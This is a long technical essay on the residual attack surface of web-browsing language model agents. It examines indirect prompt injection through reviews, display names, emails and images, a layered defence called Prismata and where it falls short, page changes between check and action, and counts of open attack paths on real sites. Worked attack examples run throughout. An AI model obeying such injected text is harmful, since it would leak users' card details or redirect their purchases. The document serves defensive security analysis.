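# Residual attack surface of web-using language model agents behind layered defences

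## How web pages can misdirect an agent, and what it means for an attack path to remain

A web agent is a language model system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user, for example to order a present, cancel a subscription or sort through a week of email. Many of the sites it visits combine content from several sources. A shop's product page, for instance, shows customer reviews, outside sellers' descriptions and advertisements alongside the shop's own menus and buttons. Anyone who can write a review, description or advertisement can include text meant for the agent instead of a human reader, which security researchers call a prompt injection. Developers respond by combining defences that limit what the agent sees, what it may click, which sites it may reach and which steps need the user's consent. The agent's residual attack surface is the set of routes that an attacker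 can still use with every defence running.

### Reading, deciding, acting

An agent works in a loop. The harness, the software around the model, captures the current page and gives it to the model with the user's task and a record of the steps so far. The model writes one next action, and the harness performs it in the browser. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security, that programmers of ordinary software largely fix the order of steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes, partly based on what it has just read. A stranger who controls some of what the agent reads therefore has a chance to influence its steps.

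Web agents act through a few simple commands. In BrowserGym, a research framework for running web agents, the harness gives each page element an identifier, and the model answers with a command to click a certain element or fill it with certain text. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a paper on a defence for web agents, observes that such a command has almost no security meaning by itself. The same click can complete a purchase, post a public reply or reset a password, depending on what the site has attached to that element. A program can check the recipient and message body in a call to an email tool, but to check "click element 101" it must first interpret a page that strangers partly wrote.

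Agents see web pages mainly as a tree of elements or as a screenshot. The browser stores each page as a tree called the Document Object Model (DOM), in which every heading, button and paragraph sits under a parent element. The browser also derives a shorter accessibility tree from the DOM, mainly for screen readers. An appendix to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) shows an example in which each line gives a number, a role such as link, heading or search box, and then the element's text or address. A model that accepts images can also work from a screenshot, which shows the page as a person would see it.

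The two views are open to different attacks. *LoginTrap* (2026) divides earlier work into textual and structural injection, through page text, HTML or the accessibility tree, and visual injection, through pop-ups, banners and advertisements. An agent that reads the HTML can take in text that the user cannot see. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched over a billion web addresses and found about 70% of the injections in places that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Words inside a picture are visible on the page, but a text filter may never process them.

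### Why the model cannot tell an order from a product review

The running example comes from Villa and Tan. Alice tells her agent to order a bow tie from an online shop. Eve, a stranger, has posted a review of the tie that includes instructions for the agent to reply to the review with Alice's card details. The attack relies on the agent reading reviews, having access to the card and being able to use the reply form. Eve has not broken into the shop or had any contact with Alice.

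This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads in order to make the agent act for the attacker. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) traces the first demonstrations to Greshake and colleagues in 2023. It describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. The attacker controls part of what the source supplies. In the shop example, the source is the product page, and Eve controls one review on it. She has no authority to direct Alice's agent, but the agent receives her text in the same input as Alice's.

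A programmer using SQL, the language of database queries, can send a command separately from a customer's entry, so that the database never runs the entry as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why language models have no equivalent. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. A developer can put tags around untrusted text such as a review, add a note that what follows is only data, or train the model to give such passages less weight. These measures help, but the tags and the note are only more tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the text without guaranteeing that it won't.

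David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. For example, Alice's agent has access to her card and login, and Eve could try to trick it into using them by posting a review that it will read.

### Cross-site prompting and its older relative

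Villa and Tan call the bow tie attack cross-site prompting, by which they mean indirect prompt injection through third-party or user content on an otherwise legitimate site. They take the name from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a script into a page of a legitimate site and the victim's browser runs it as though it were the site's own code. Both attacks enter where a site lets outsiders add content. Both can also misuse the site's own features, such as messages, reviews and account settings, so an attacker can extract stolen data without the victim leaving the site.

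The comparison does not extend to the defences. Code has a grammar, so a site can run every review through a sanitiser that removes anything a browser might execute. Eve's review is ordinary English and contains nothing for the sanitiser to remove. A browser can also load an advertisement in a sandboxed frame, a separate document with restricted rights, so the advertisement's script cannot access the shop's page around it. That separation is lost once the harness copies the advertisement's words into the model's input, because nothing in the input assigns one passage fewer rights than another.

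A second difference partly favours the defender. An injected instruction works only on some attempts, whereas an injected script runs every time its conditions hold. The script can also do whatever the page's own scripts can do, while a hijacked agent is limited to the actions on its list, which in BrowserGym do not include running arbitrary code. This limit makes controlling the agent's actions a promising defence.

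### The kinds of layer, and whether they can finish the job

Six kinds of defence recur:

- Model training teaches the model to follow the user and disregard commands that turn up in page content.
- Injection detectors scan content for hostile instructions.
- Restricted input removes or hides parts of the page that the task does not need.
- Action gates check whether an element or action falls within the scope of the user's task.
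- Site limits confine the agent to certain addresses.
- User approval stops the agent before a consequential step until the user confirms it.

Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, combines several of these. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an adversarially trained model, monitoring, system-level safeguards, confirmation requests for purchases and emails, and a mode in which the agent browses without the user's logins. OpenAI also trained a second model to attack the agent. This model could test an injection in a simulator, see how the target agent reasoned and acted, and revise the injection before settling on it. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox carried the injection. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive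 instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks found this way, but wrote in the same post that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

David C reaches a similar view to OpenAI's for different reasons. OpenAI was reporting on its continuing work to fix weaknesses as attacks emerge, while he argues from how the models are built that injection may never be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be, and that organisations should manage it as a residual risk. His piece is a signed argument, not a proof, and OpenAI's is a vendor's account of its own product. Still, they agree on little beyond the main point, and neither he nor OpenAI, which is selling the agent, has an obvious motive to overstate the difficulty.

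Their doubt concerns the model, and ordinary code outside it can still forbid an action absolutely. David C recommends putting the main effort there. He cites a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's content keeps only that party's privileges. In the shop example, the rule would stop Eve, because she has no right to Alice's card. It would also stop the purchase, because the agent has just read Eve's review and would keep only her privileges, which don't include spending Alice's money. Tasks that require an agent both to read untrusted content and to take privileged actions are common on the web, and a defence that allows them has to leave some attack path open.

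### From attack surface to residual attack surface

The term "attack surface" comes from work on operating systems. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing wanted to find out whether a new version of Windows was safer than the last. They thought counting known bugs was a poor measure because it misses bugs nobody has found. Instead, they counted opportunities for attack, using twenty weighted features such as open network sockets, enabled guest accounts and files that anyone may alter. They grouped these under targets and enablers (what the attacker wants to control and what they use to get there), channels and protocols, and access rights. Their formal model always includes the system, the threat and the attacker's goal. Reducing the attack surface means making the system behave so that this threat cannot achieve this goal.

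Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, made the idea exact. For a system $s$ in an environment $E$, the attack surface is a triple

$$\langle M_E,\ C_E,\ I_E \rangle$$

where $M_E$ is the set of entry and exit points (the routines through which data comes in or goes out), $C_E$ the set of channels, and $I_E$ the set of untrusted data items, meaning stored data that the system and an attacker can both reach. One surface is larger than another if each of its three sets contains the other's counterpart and at least one contains more. They prove that, other things equal, the system with the larger surface admits every potential attack that the smaller one admits and some more besides. A large surface need not mean many flaws. It means that whatever flaws exist are easier to reach or costlier when someone does, and so Manadhata and Wing weigh each resource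 by the damage it could do against the effort of gaining access to it.

Much of this carries over to Alice's agent. The routines that capture pages are entry points, those that click and type are exit points, the connections to websites are channels, and Eve's review is an untrusted data item that she writes once and many agents may read. The definition of a vulnerability carries over less well. Howard and colleagues define it as behaviour that the actual system shows but the intended one does not, for instance because a programmer forgot to check the length of an input. When an agent obeys Eve, there is no forgotten check to restore, because acting on written instructions is the model's normal work. Counting data items is also of little use on the web, where a popular product may have thousands of reviews. The risk depends on whether any of them starts an attack path, which is a chain from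 content an attacker controls to an action or data leak the attacker wants.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, supply the subtraction that "residual" implies. If $X_t$ is the set of attacks that the defended system admits at time $t$, and $D_t$ the set of attacks against which the current defence is effective, then what remains is

$$V_t = X_t \setminus D_t .$$

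Whether an attack path remains depends on what "effective" means, and the analyst must fix that meaning beforehand. For a system that always behaves the same way, it can mean that the harmful outcome no longer occurs. For a system that behaves partly by chance, as language models usually do, it can mean that the outcome's probability is below a chosen threshold. Suppose a version of Eve's review works once in 200 attempts. The defence is effective against it at a threshold of 1% but not at 0.1%.

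Their unit is the single attack, down to its wording and circumstances. A path is broader and can include many attacks. Eve can phrase her demand in many ways, but every version goes from her review through the model's input to the reply form. A detector that recognises one phrasing stops one attack and leaves the path open. A harness that disables the reply form during the purchase closes the path to every phrasing. The residual attack surface is the set of attack paths that stay open, under a stated threat model, when all defences are running. The defences count as part of the system. If a detector is itself a language model, it also reads the review, so Eve can try to mislead it too.

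Majumdar and Chavan work out when a developer could find and fix attacks until none remained. They assume a fixed list of $N$ attacks, where each unresolved attack has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of discovery in every round of testing, developers repair whatever testing finds, and no later update undoes a repair. The probability that any attack remains after $t$ rounds is then at most $N(1-\epsilon)^t$. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovering each one per round, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none is left. The result is weaker if the list is endless, because a defence may cover the first attack in round one, the second in round two and so on, eventually covering each attack but never all of them at once. Natural language looks much more like the endless list. David C makes the same point against filters for known bad phrases, which an attacker can always reword.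 OpenAI's loop of attack and retraining can make the agent harder to fool with each repair, but it cannot by itself show that an attack path has closed.

### Exposure, compromise and harm

Reports of attacks on agents often conflate three events. The agent is exposed when hostile text reaches the model that chooses its actions. It is compromised when it follows instructions in that text. Harm occurs when someone loses something as a result, such as money, private data or control of an account.

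Web-using models already encounter injected instructions routinely, but they obey them much less often. Khodayari and colleagues searched half of one monthly web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, checked the matches, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Two further search services brought the total to about 15,400. They then had 13 models summarise affected pages in 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The exposure count is a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses injections that use new wording or appear in images. The compliance rates describe injections now on the web, 95% of which follow one of 54 templates, and they come from summarisers, which have little power to do damage. An attacker who writes for one particular agent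 and revises after each failure should succeed more often.

An agent can also be compromised without causing harm. Villa and Tan count an attack as successful once the agent clicks a planted link or fills in a planted form. This is a sensible threshold for a test, although some of these clicks would not harm the user. An approval step may also stop a compromised agent just before it posts the card details, if Alice reads what she is approving.

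### Three hard cases

Suppose Alice's agent reads Eve's review, ignores the instructions and buys the tie. The agent was exposed to the attack but not compromised, though the defences may not be the reason. Villa and Tan therefore score separately whether the agent fell for the attack and whether their defence had removed or disarmed it. Against a pop-up that falsely announced that the task was complete, the defended agent never fell for the attack, but the defence had removed or disarmed the pop-up in only 95.8% of the steps scored. In the remaining steps, the model ignored it without help from the defence. If only the model's judgement blocked an attack path on one occasion, that path is still open, unless the threat model accepts failure rates below a set threshold and someone has measured a rate below it against the relevant kind of attacker.

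Suppose Eve's review makes false claims instead of giving instructions, saying that her tie is superb and the rival brand falls apart. Alice asked for the best-reviewed tie, so the agent buys Eve's. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection and classify it separately from indirect prompt injection. The agent did its job on false information, so Alice is harmed without any compromise in the sense above. Villa and Tan exclude the case because the task requires permission to read reviews and buy a tie, and they regard fake reviews as a platform moderation problem that predates web agents. That exclusion is reasonable for a defence that works by limiting permissions, but a stranger's text can still lead Alice's agent to buy what the stranger wants. This path belongs in the residual attack surface of any threat model that lists "change what the user buys" among the attacker's goals.

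The last case is an attack outside the threat model. For example, Eve might hide her instructions in a picture that the agent sees in a screenshot. Villa and Tan's defence handles only text, and they acknowledge that image attacks still work against an agent that uses the defence. They don't count this path in the residual, but the agent is still exposed to it.

A residual attack surface can be measured only after someone specifies which attackers count. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes threat models by the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Changing any of these can add or remove attack paths even if the agent stays the same. Position alone makes a large difference in Khodayari and colleagues' data. Of the 12,075 injections they found in the web archive, the site's own operator had placed 9,731, third parties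 such as employers posting job advertisements 2,124, and users writing comments 220. Cross-site prompting by definition assumes an honest site, so it excludes the operators' injections, about four fifths of the total. Many of these were meant to deter or identify automated visitors rather than to steal from anyone, but an agent that browses the open web will still encounter them.

Howard and colleagues compared two systems only under the same threat model, and the same restriction applies to agents. If one developer reports no open paths from text reviews on honest shops, and another reports three from text and images on any site, the second developer's agent may well be safer.

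## Gating actions and parsing pages by their structure

An action gate cannot evaluate a click from the command alone. It also needs the page to determine what the clicked element does, and Eve wrote part of Alice's shop page. Villa and Tan call this difficulty web entanglement. Before a defence can set a policy, it has to separate the site's own structure from strangers' content, and in doing so it may process text written to mislead it.

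Agents that work through tools mostly avoid the problem, because a defence such as CaMeL can plan from the tools' definitions without reading untrusted data. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* contrasts these agents with web agents, which must look at the rendered page before they can plan. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists a "semantic gap" in enforcing policies among the basic challenges of confining browser agents.

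Developers could record by hand which parts of a site hold strangers' content and what each button does, but Villa and Tan argue that this does not scale to the web's many small sites. Their system, Prismata, works out these labels while the agent browses, and tries to do so without showing strangers' words to the model that makes the decision.

### From captured page to permitted click

Prismata runs between the browser and the agent's model. After every action, the harness captures the page's HTML and accessibility tree, and Prismata works on that copy without changing the live page.

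The action gate lists every button, link and form field and traces the critical path to each one, the chain of page elements from the root of the document down to that element. A language model receives only this path and Alice's task, and decides whether the element is in scope. The path to "Add to basket" might run from the page body through a product panel to the button. Eve's review is on another branch, so the model does not receive her text when it checks that button.

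Biba parsing labels each part of the page according to who wrote it: the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as an outside seller, or an external source such as an advertiser. The labelling model starts at the root and moves down one level at a time. At each level it receives the current element and its ancestors, while Prismata masks the element's children and siblings. The model fixes the element's label before Prismata reveals the next level, and no element can have a more trusted label than its parent.

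Untrusted content often comes after a structural cue, such as a heading, an accessibility label like "Customer Reviews" or a class name like "review-card". Once the labeller finds such a cue, everything below it in the page's structure inherits the label, and Prismata stops checking that branch. It then removes the branch or, if the task needs the content, leaves it readable but unusable.

A third model, the policy model, receives only the text of the task and selects the kinds of authors whose content the task requires. For example, cancelling a subscription requires only the site's own content, but ordering the best-reviewed tie also requires reviews.

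Ordinary code then applies the results. It deletes the branches marked for removal from the captured copy and disables the identifiers of elements that the agent may read but not use. When the agent's model replies with an action, the code looks up the target again and rejects the action if the label does not allow it. The process repeats at every step, so content that loads later goes through it on the next capture.

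### What the 1977 model contributes

The name comes from Kenneth Biba, who set out several integrity policies in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Biba was concerned with who could corrupt information, whereas military computer security had concentrated on who could read secrets. One of his examples is a database of transport routes that many unimportant programs may safely read, but that logistics programs depend on in a national emergency. He describes both direct sabotage, such as overwriting the database, and indirect sabotage, in which a program goes wrong because it uses data or procedures from a malicious source. A prompt injection resembles indirect sabotage.

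Biba gives an integrity level to each subject (an active element, such as a running program) and each object (a store of information). Under his low-water mark policy, a subject $s$ that reads an object $o$ falls to the lower of the two levels:

$$il'(s) = \min(il(s),\ il(o))$$

The subject may then modify only objects at or below its new level. Biba proves that if information passes from object to object through a chain of such reads and writes, the last object's level cannot exceed the first's. He also admits that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", since a subject that reads the wrong object can lose the right to modify things it needs and can recover only by starting again. If Alice's agent read Eve's review, it would fall to Eve's level and could no longer buy the tie. The privilege rule that David C cites leads to the same deadlock.

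Biba's strict integrity policy keeps levels fixed and forbids a subject from reading objects below its level or writing to objects above it. Young notes in *Modeling Integrity*, a university lecture, that this policy is now called the Biba model and is the dual of Bell–LaPadula, the standard model for confidentiality. Prismata adapts both rules. "No read down" means that the labeller receives no content from further down the tree when it labels an element, and "no write up" means that nothing below an element can raise that element's label.

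The resemblance has limits. In Biba's mandatory policies, people outside the system decide how important each object is and the system cannot revise their decision, whereas Prismata uses a language model to infer the labels from the wording of the page. The rules also protect the labeller more than the agent, which still reads Eve's review if the task calls for reviews and can still make purchases. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Biba's third policy, the ring policy, lets any subject read any object, on the assumption that subjects process their inputs correctly. Alice's agent relies on much the same assumption for whatever Prismata leaves in view.

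### Three places for an injection

Each element $e$ ends up with the more restrictive of its two permissions:

$$\text{cap}(e) = \min\big(\text{cap}_{\text{gate}}(e),\ \text{cap}_{\text{Biba}}(e)\big)$$

Villa and Tan call a label injection-free if no untrusted content on the critical path was an input to the labelling decision. One injection-free label per element is enough for their argument, because the final permission cannot exceed it. Whether an element has such a label depends on where the injection is.

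In the first case, Eve's review asks for Alice's card details in a reply. The critical path to the reply button runs through the reviews section and the box around her review, but not through her text, which is in a paragraph beside the button. Her text therefore doesn't change the gate's input. The gate should disable the button because replying to a review isn't part of ordering a tie. Her text is also off the path to the password settings, so they are safe from her review too.

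In the second case, the injection lies on the path but a structural cue comes first. Suppose the shop prints the reviewer's name on each reply button, and Eve has registered a display name that contains instructions. Her words are now part of the element under judgement, and the gate may believe them. Biba parsing, working down from the root, reaches a container labelled "Customer Reviews" before it reaches the button. It marks everything inside as user content, read-only at most, and never gets as far as Eve's name. The minimum is read-only, whatever the gate decided. (A label on the container is probably a safer cue than a heading. HTML headings often sit beside the content they announce, and the labeller cannot see siblings.)

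The third case has no cue. Suppose the shop's software generates meaningless class names and the reviews have no label, so that Eve's display name is the first sign of a stranger's content. The gate and the Biba parser both read her name before deciding, so one well-chosen name might cause both to mislabel the button as part of the checkout. That error would affect only elements whose critical path includes her text, and the password settings would keep their clean label. Eve also needs a usable text box for the card number. If the path to that box doesn't contain her name, the gate can still disable it, and the button will have nothing to send. Villa and Tan place about 0.1% of the untrusted paths they sampled in this case.

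### How firm the premises are

Villa and Tan present their security argument as an informal proof. They argue that an attacker must influence the gate, influence the Biba parser or get past the enforcement code. An attacker can influence both labels only by getting past the code, which they say is impossible because the code checks every action and takes no instructions from a language model.

MITRE's report sets three requirements for a reference monitor, the component that rules on every access in a secure system. It must check all accesses, be protected from unauthorised changes, and behave in a provably correct way. Prismata's enforcement code could plausibly meet all three for actions that target page elements, but the labels it enforces come from language models, for which no comparable proof exists.

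#### A closed set of actions

Villa and Tan state in their proof that every action targets a page element by identifier, but their appendix lists actions that have no target element for the code to look up. The agent can switch tabs, open a new one, go back or forward, wait, message the user, or report that the task is impossible. In the action set for WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks on web agents, it can also go directly to a web address.

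Most of these actions offer an attacker little, but a message to the user ends the task, so an injection that convinces the agent it has finished can stop Alice's purchase without a click. Direct navigation is more serious, because an agent that can open any address could write the card number into an address on Eve's server and visit it. The standard action set for WebArena, the test sites used in the main experiments, omits this command, and the proof is sounder for that set. An agent that has the command needs a separate limit on where it can go.

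The check also restricts which element the agent uses more than what it does there. The agent can type any text into a permitted field, or press a key combination on a permitted element, and on some sites that combination may trigger a shortcut that works across the whole page. The premise fits some other agents less well. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that click screen coordinates and agents that run scripts in the page. Prismata would need a way to match coordinates to labelled elements, and an agent that may run any script has no closed set of actions.

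#### No hostile code on the site

The threat model assumes an honest site that keeps strangers' scripts out of its own pages, so Eve's scripts can run only in sandboxed frames. With a script on the shop's own origin, she could rename containers, forge headings or change what a button does after the gate has approved it. She would hardly need the agent, because her script could use Alice's session directly. Excluding such scripts is reasonable, but it makes Prismata's guarantee depend on how well each shop prevents cross-site scripting.

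#### Correct labels from clean input

An injection-free label can still be wrong. A button marked "Continue" might go to payment or start a paid membership, and the path above it may not show which. Villa and Tan acknowledge a trade-off between integrity and accuracy. A labeller that could see an element's children as well as its parents might label it more accurately, but it would also be exposed to anything strangers had written there.

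Labelling mistakes in Biba parsing are harder to recover from in one direction than in the other. If the labeller mistakes the checkout panel for user content, every button inside becomes unusable and Alice cannot buy the tie. If it mistakes the reviews section for the shop's own content, it can still correct the error when it labels the elements inside, because their labels may be lower than the section's. The gate's mistakes show no such pattern. In a comparison with expert annotations, each of the six models tested as labellers reached at least 93% precision, meaning that the expert would also have admitted at least 93% of the elements the model admitted.

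Eve could exploit a labelling mistake without influencing any label. If the gate regularly admits a harmful button on a popular shop, she only has to find the button and write a review that sends agents to it. The three cases do not cover this attack because they concern only who can influence a label, not whether the label is right.

#### A policy that fits the task

The policy model reads only Alice's request, so nothing on the page can influence it. But it must choose which page content to admit without knowing the site. The agent doesn't need reviews to "order a new bow tie", but it does to "order the best-reviewed bow tie", and it might need almost anything to "sort out my order". A policy that admits too little stops the task, but admitting more than the task needs leaves more of Eve's text in view. The policy's choices are also coarse. If it admits user content so that the agent can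 read reviews, it admits Eve's text too.

Relying on "only Alice's request" also assumes that the request contains no untrusted text. If she pastes in a stranger's email and asks the agent to deal with it, the email becomes part of the task that both the policy model and the gate read. An injection in the email would bypass the page's structure entirely.

### Attacks through images

Prismata's text filter doesn't stop attacks that use images. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting injections in screenshots, describes two forms. One draws readable instructions into the page, and the other alters pixels to change the model's behaviour without adding readable text. Image attacks also differ in how much of the page the attacker must control. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) alters the pixels of the rendered page by changing its source code, which someone posting a review on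 an honest shop's site normally can't do, though anyone who can upload a product photo controls a single image on the page.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tested that narrower attack on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a test shop. The attacker controlled one image, such as a product thumbnail, and could not change the page's code or the user's request. They kept only tasks in which the agent, without the attack, succeeded and chose an item other than the attacker's. Under attack, the browser clicked the attacker's item at 91.9% of the targeted decision points, averaged over four agent configurations. The best of the other attacks they adapted to the same target averaged 17.4%. In full runs with one of the agents, nearly every wrong choice led to a completed purchase, booking or selection.

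These are worst-case figures. The researchers prepared each image with full access to the agent's code and model weights, and the models were fairly small and open. The same images worked 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on close relatives of the original model, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families. The lower range is probably the better guide for agents that run on closed commercial models, although an attacker who can try many images may do better than one whose image is fixed in advance.

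Three defences designed for web agents helped little, leaving the attack's success rate between 86.5% and 91.9%. Adding heavy random noise to the images cut it to 45.7%, but also lowered the agent's accuracy on undisturbed tasks from 100% to 58.5%.

Extending an action gate to agents that work from screenshots could still limit the damage. Villa and Tan suggest mapping their permissions onto the screenshot, though they have not built this. An image could still misdirect the model, but the harness would block a click on the password settings. It would not block the clicks that Han and colleagues induced, because the user asked the agent to choose a product.

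### Pages that change between reading and acting

An agent decides from a copy of the page, and the live page can change while it decides. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a term from operating systems, where a program might check a file and then open a different one that an attacker has put in its place. Jiang and colleagues write $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ for the element or value that action $a$ refers to when the page is in state $s$. The flaw occurs when the page moves from state $s_c$ at the check to a different state $s_u$ at the moment of use, and

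$$\text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

They tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. On some pages the target moved or was covered. On others a price or stock level changed, or a one-time code expired. All ten agents failed on at least one of these kinds of change. Seven failed when the layout shifted, typically because they clicked a screen position that now held something else. The other three select their target by identifier, as Prismata's agent does, and they handled layout shifts but failed the other tests. In one of those tests, the user had allowed a purchase at up to $600 and the agent saw a price of $500, but the price rose to $700 before the click. The identifier gave no protection because the button was still the same.

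In their threat model, the attacker controls the site or page the agent visits, so deliberate attacks of this kind fall outside cross-site prompting. Legitimate sites can cause similar errors by accident. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement that loaded late covered the spot where a reader would click to continue.

Jiang and colleagues propose monitoring the page for changes while the agent plans, checking the record just before acting, and cancelling the action if something relevant has changed. They added this to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced an error at least once without the check, and none did with it. A warning in the agent's prompt made no difference. The check adds under 0.05 seconds per step and shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed from roughly ten seconds of planning to the 0.13 seconds or so between the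 check and the click. They argue that an attacker could not reliably time a change to fall within that gap. However, the check can raise false alarms, because many sites constantly refresh advertisements and widgets, and each refresh may halt the agent and interrupt the user.

### Tasks that need strangers' content in full

Prismata protects an agent by removing a stranger's content or making it read-only, but some tasks allow neither. Suppose Alice sells ties and asks her agent to answer every question that shoppers have left on her listings. The agent has to read the questions and use the reply box under each one, so a gate that works properly will approve both. Eve can then post a question about something Alice would not want to reveal. Villa and Tan acknowledge such tasks but leave them to future work, suggesting that a quarantined agent with few powers could handle the untrusted part.

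### The price in time and money

Prismata queries a model about many page elements, and these queries account for most of its overhead. In matched runs of 20 tasks, the agent's own model requests took 1,649.8 seconds on average without Prismata and 1,781.4 with it. The policy model added 459.0 seconds, the action gate 1,098.2 and Biba parsing 789.6, bringing the total request time to about two and a half times what it was without Prismata. Prismata sends many labelling requests at once, so a user's wait may grow by less than the total request time does.

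The cost rose by less, from $1.11 to $1.62 per run, or from about 5.5 to 8 cents a task. These are simulated prices that assume heavy caching. Prismata can often reuse a label because sites repeat the same layout from page to page, and the model provider charges less for input it has already processed. Caching saved $2.92 per run, and without it the total would have been about $4.50. An agent that visits a new site for every task would save less. The share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present also fell slightly, from 29.9% to 26.6%.

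Prismata labels the page after the harness captures it and before the agent acts. Villa and Tan say that Prismata adds no new way for the page to drift from the captured copy, because the agent and the defence work from the same snapshot. But unless the labels are already cached, labelling delays the agent's click, which gives a price on the page, for example, more time to change. A check like Jiang and colleagues', run just before the click, would catch most such changes.

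## Counting the attack paths that remain on real pages

Prismata's security argument has one admitted gap, which occurs when a stranger's text lies on the critical path to a button and no structural cue comes before it. How much this matters depends on how often real sites build their pages that way. Villa and Tan tried to count such paths on a sample of real pages and arrived at a figure of about 0.1%. That figure is based on a small count, and the percentage changes considerably depending on the denominator.

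### What went into the count

Half of the pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and half from Mind2Web, a dataset of pages recorded during tasks on real sites. For the Common Crawl half, Villa and Tan started with the top 10,000 domains in Tranco, a popularity ranking made for researchers, and drew 100 archived pages per domain. This left 2,832 domains. They don't explain why the others dropped out, though the archive may have held too few of their pages. They kept one page per domain for labelling and added an equal number of Mind2Web pages, for a total of 5,664.

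The paper's introduction gives a different size, "1,500+" of the most visited sites, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The larger figure is safer because the method section is consistent with itself (twice 2,832 is 5,664). The smaller one might be left over from an earlier draft or count only the sites with untrusted content, but both explanations are guesses.

Two language models did most of the annotation. The first flagged every element on each page that belonged to a public user, a hosted party or an external source, and treated everything else as the site's own. Villa and Tan adjusted its instructions by hand, using pages they had checked themselves. The model flagged 90,408 elements, and the route from the root to each one is an untrusted path. Common Crawl supplied 24,992 of these, about 9 per page, and Mind2Web 65,416, about 23 per page. Part of the difference is probably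 that Common Crawl saves the HTML a server sends without running the page's scripts, which many sites use to load their reviews and advertisements.

The second model read each untrusted path from the root down and marked where a structural cue first announced the untrusted content. Villa and Tan then asked which paths could matter to the action gate. They called a path actionable if the untrusted content had something below it that an agent could click or fill:

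- a visible form control, or a label attached to one
- a link
- an element with an interactive accessibility role, such as "button"
- an element with a click handler written into its HTML
- an editable region, or an element that the keyboard can reach through a tab index

Of the paths, 1,086 (1.2%) passed this test. Most content from strangers is plain text with nothing underneath, like the paragraph in Eve's review. The second model found a cue before the action in 992 of the 1,086 paths, leaving 94 in which it found none.

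The definition may miss some exposed elements. Read literally, it excludes a link or button whose own text a stranger wrote, such as a forum thread's title that links to the thread. The gate reads an element's own text as well as its ancestors, so such a title could influence the gate. It is unclear from Villa and Tan's description whether they counted these elements. The definition also excludes a plain box that becomes clickable only when a script attaches a handler to it, unless the box also has a role or tab index.

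### What 94 is a share of

The 94 paths are 0.10% of all untrusted paths, the figure that Villa and Tan emphasise. This is a reasonable measure of how likely a stranger's text on a page is to be in a position that could mislead both labelling steps. But nearly 99% of untrusted paths have nothing to click below them, so adding a thousand plain-text comments to the sample would lower the percentage without making any button safer.

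Among the actionable paths, 8.7% lacked a structural cue. This is the better measure of how dependable these cues are, because it covers only the cases in which Prismata needs one.

A user would probably care more about the rate per page, which is 94 in 5,664, or about one open path for every 60 pages. Suppose Alice's agent loads 40 pages in a morning of errands, and suppose the open paths were spread evenly, with no more than one to a page. The chance of meeting at least one would be

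$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{94}{5664}\right)^{40} \approx 0.49,$$

or about half. The same 94 paths can therefore support "one in a thousand" and "every other morning".

Both figures measure opportunities for attack, not successful attacks, and most opportunities go unused. To exploit an open path, Eve must be able to write in that place, and the element below must do something she wants. Her text must then mislead both the gate and the Biba parser, which may still label the element correctly after reading it, and the agent must obey her. Villa and Tan also argue that 79 of the 94 are ordinary links that a well-built site makes harmless, which would leave 15.

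Injections are much rarer than places to put them. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl by Khodayari and colleagues that found 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one per 78,000. Even if the crawl had missed 99 of every 100 injections, the rate would be one per 780 addresses, still well below one open path per 60 pages. Attackers have had little reason so far to look for paths that only matter against a defence like Prismata, so the current low rate is weak evidence of what they would do if many agents used such a defence.

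### Sampling error is the smaller worry

If the 94 open paths occurred independently of one another, a 95% interval for the expected count would run from roughly 76 to 115, or from one per 75 pages to one per 49. Sampling error of that size would not change the interpretation of the result. But the independence assumption is questionable, and the interval leaves out two other sources of error.

Open paths probably cluster by site, because sites reuse their layouts. If a shop's template puts a customer's name around the reply button without a cue, every product page on that shop has the same flaw. Clustering is especially likely in the Mind2Web half, where several pages can come from one task on one site. Villa and Tan's caching results also suggest that layouts repeat, since the share of page structure that Prismata had already processed rose sharply as it worked through more pages from the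 same Mind2Web site.

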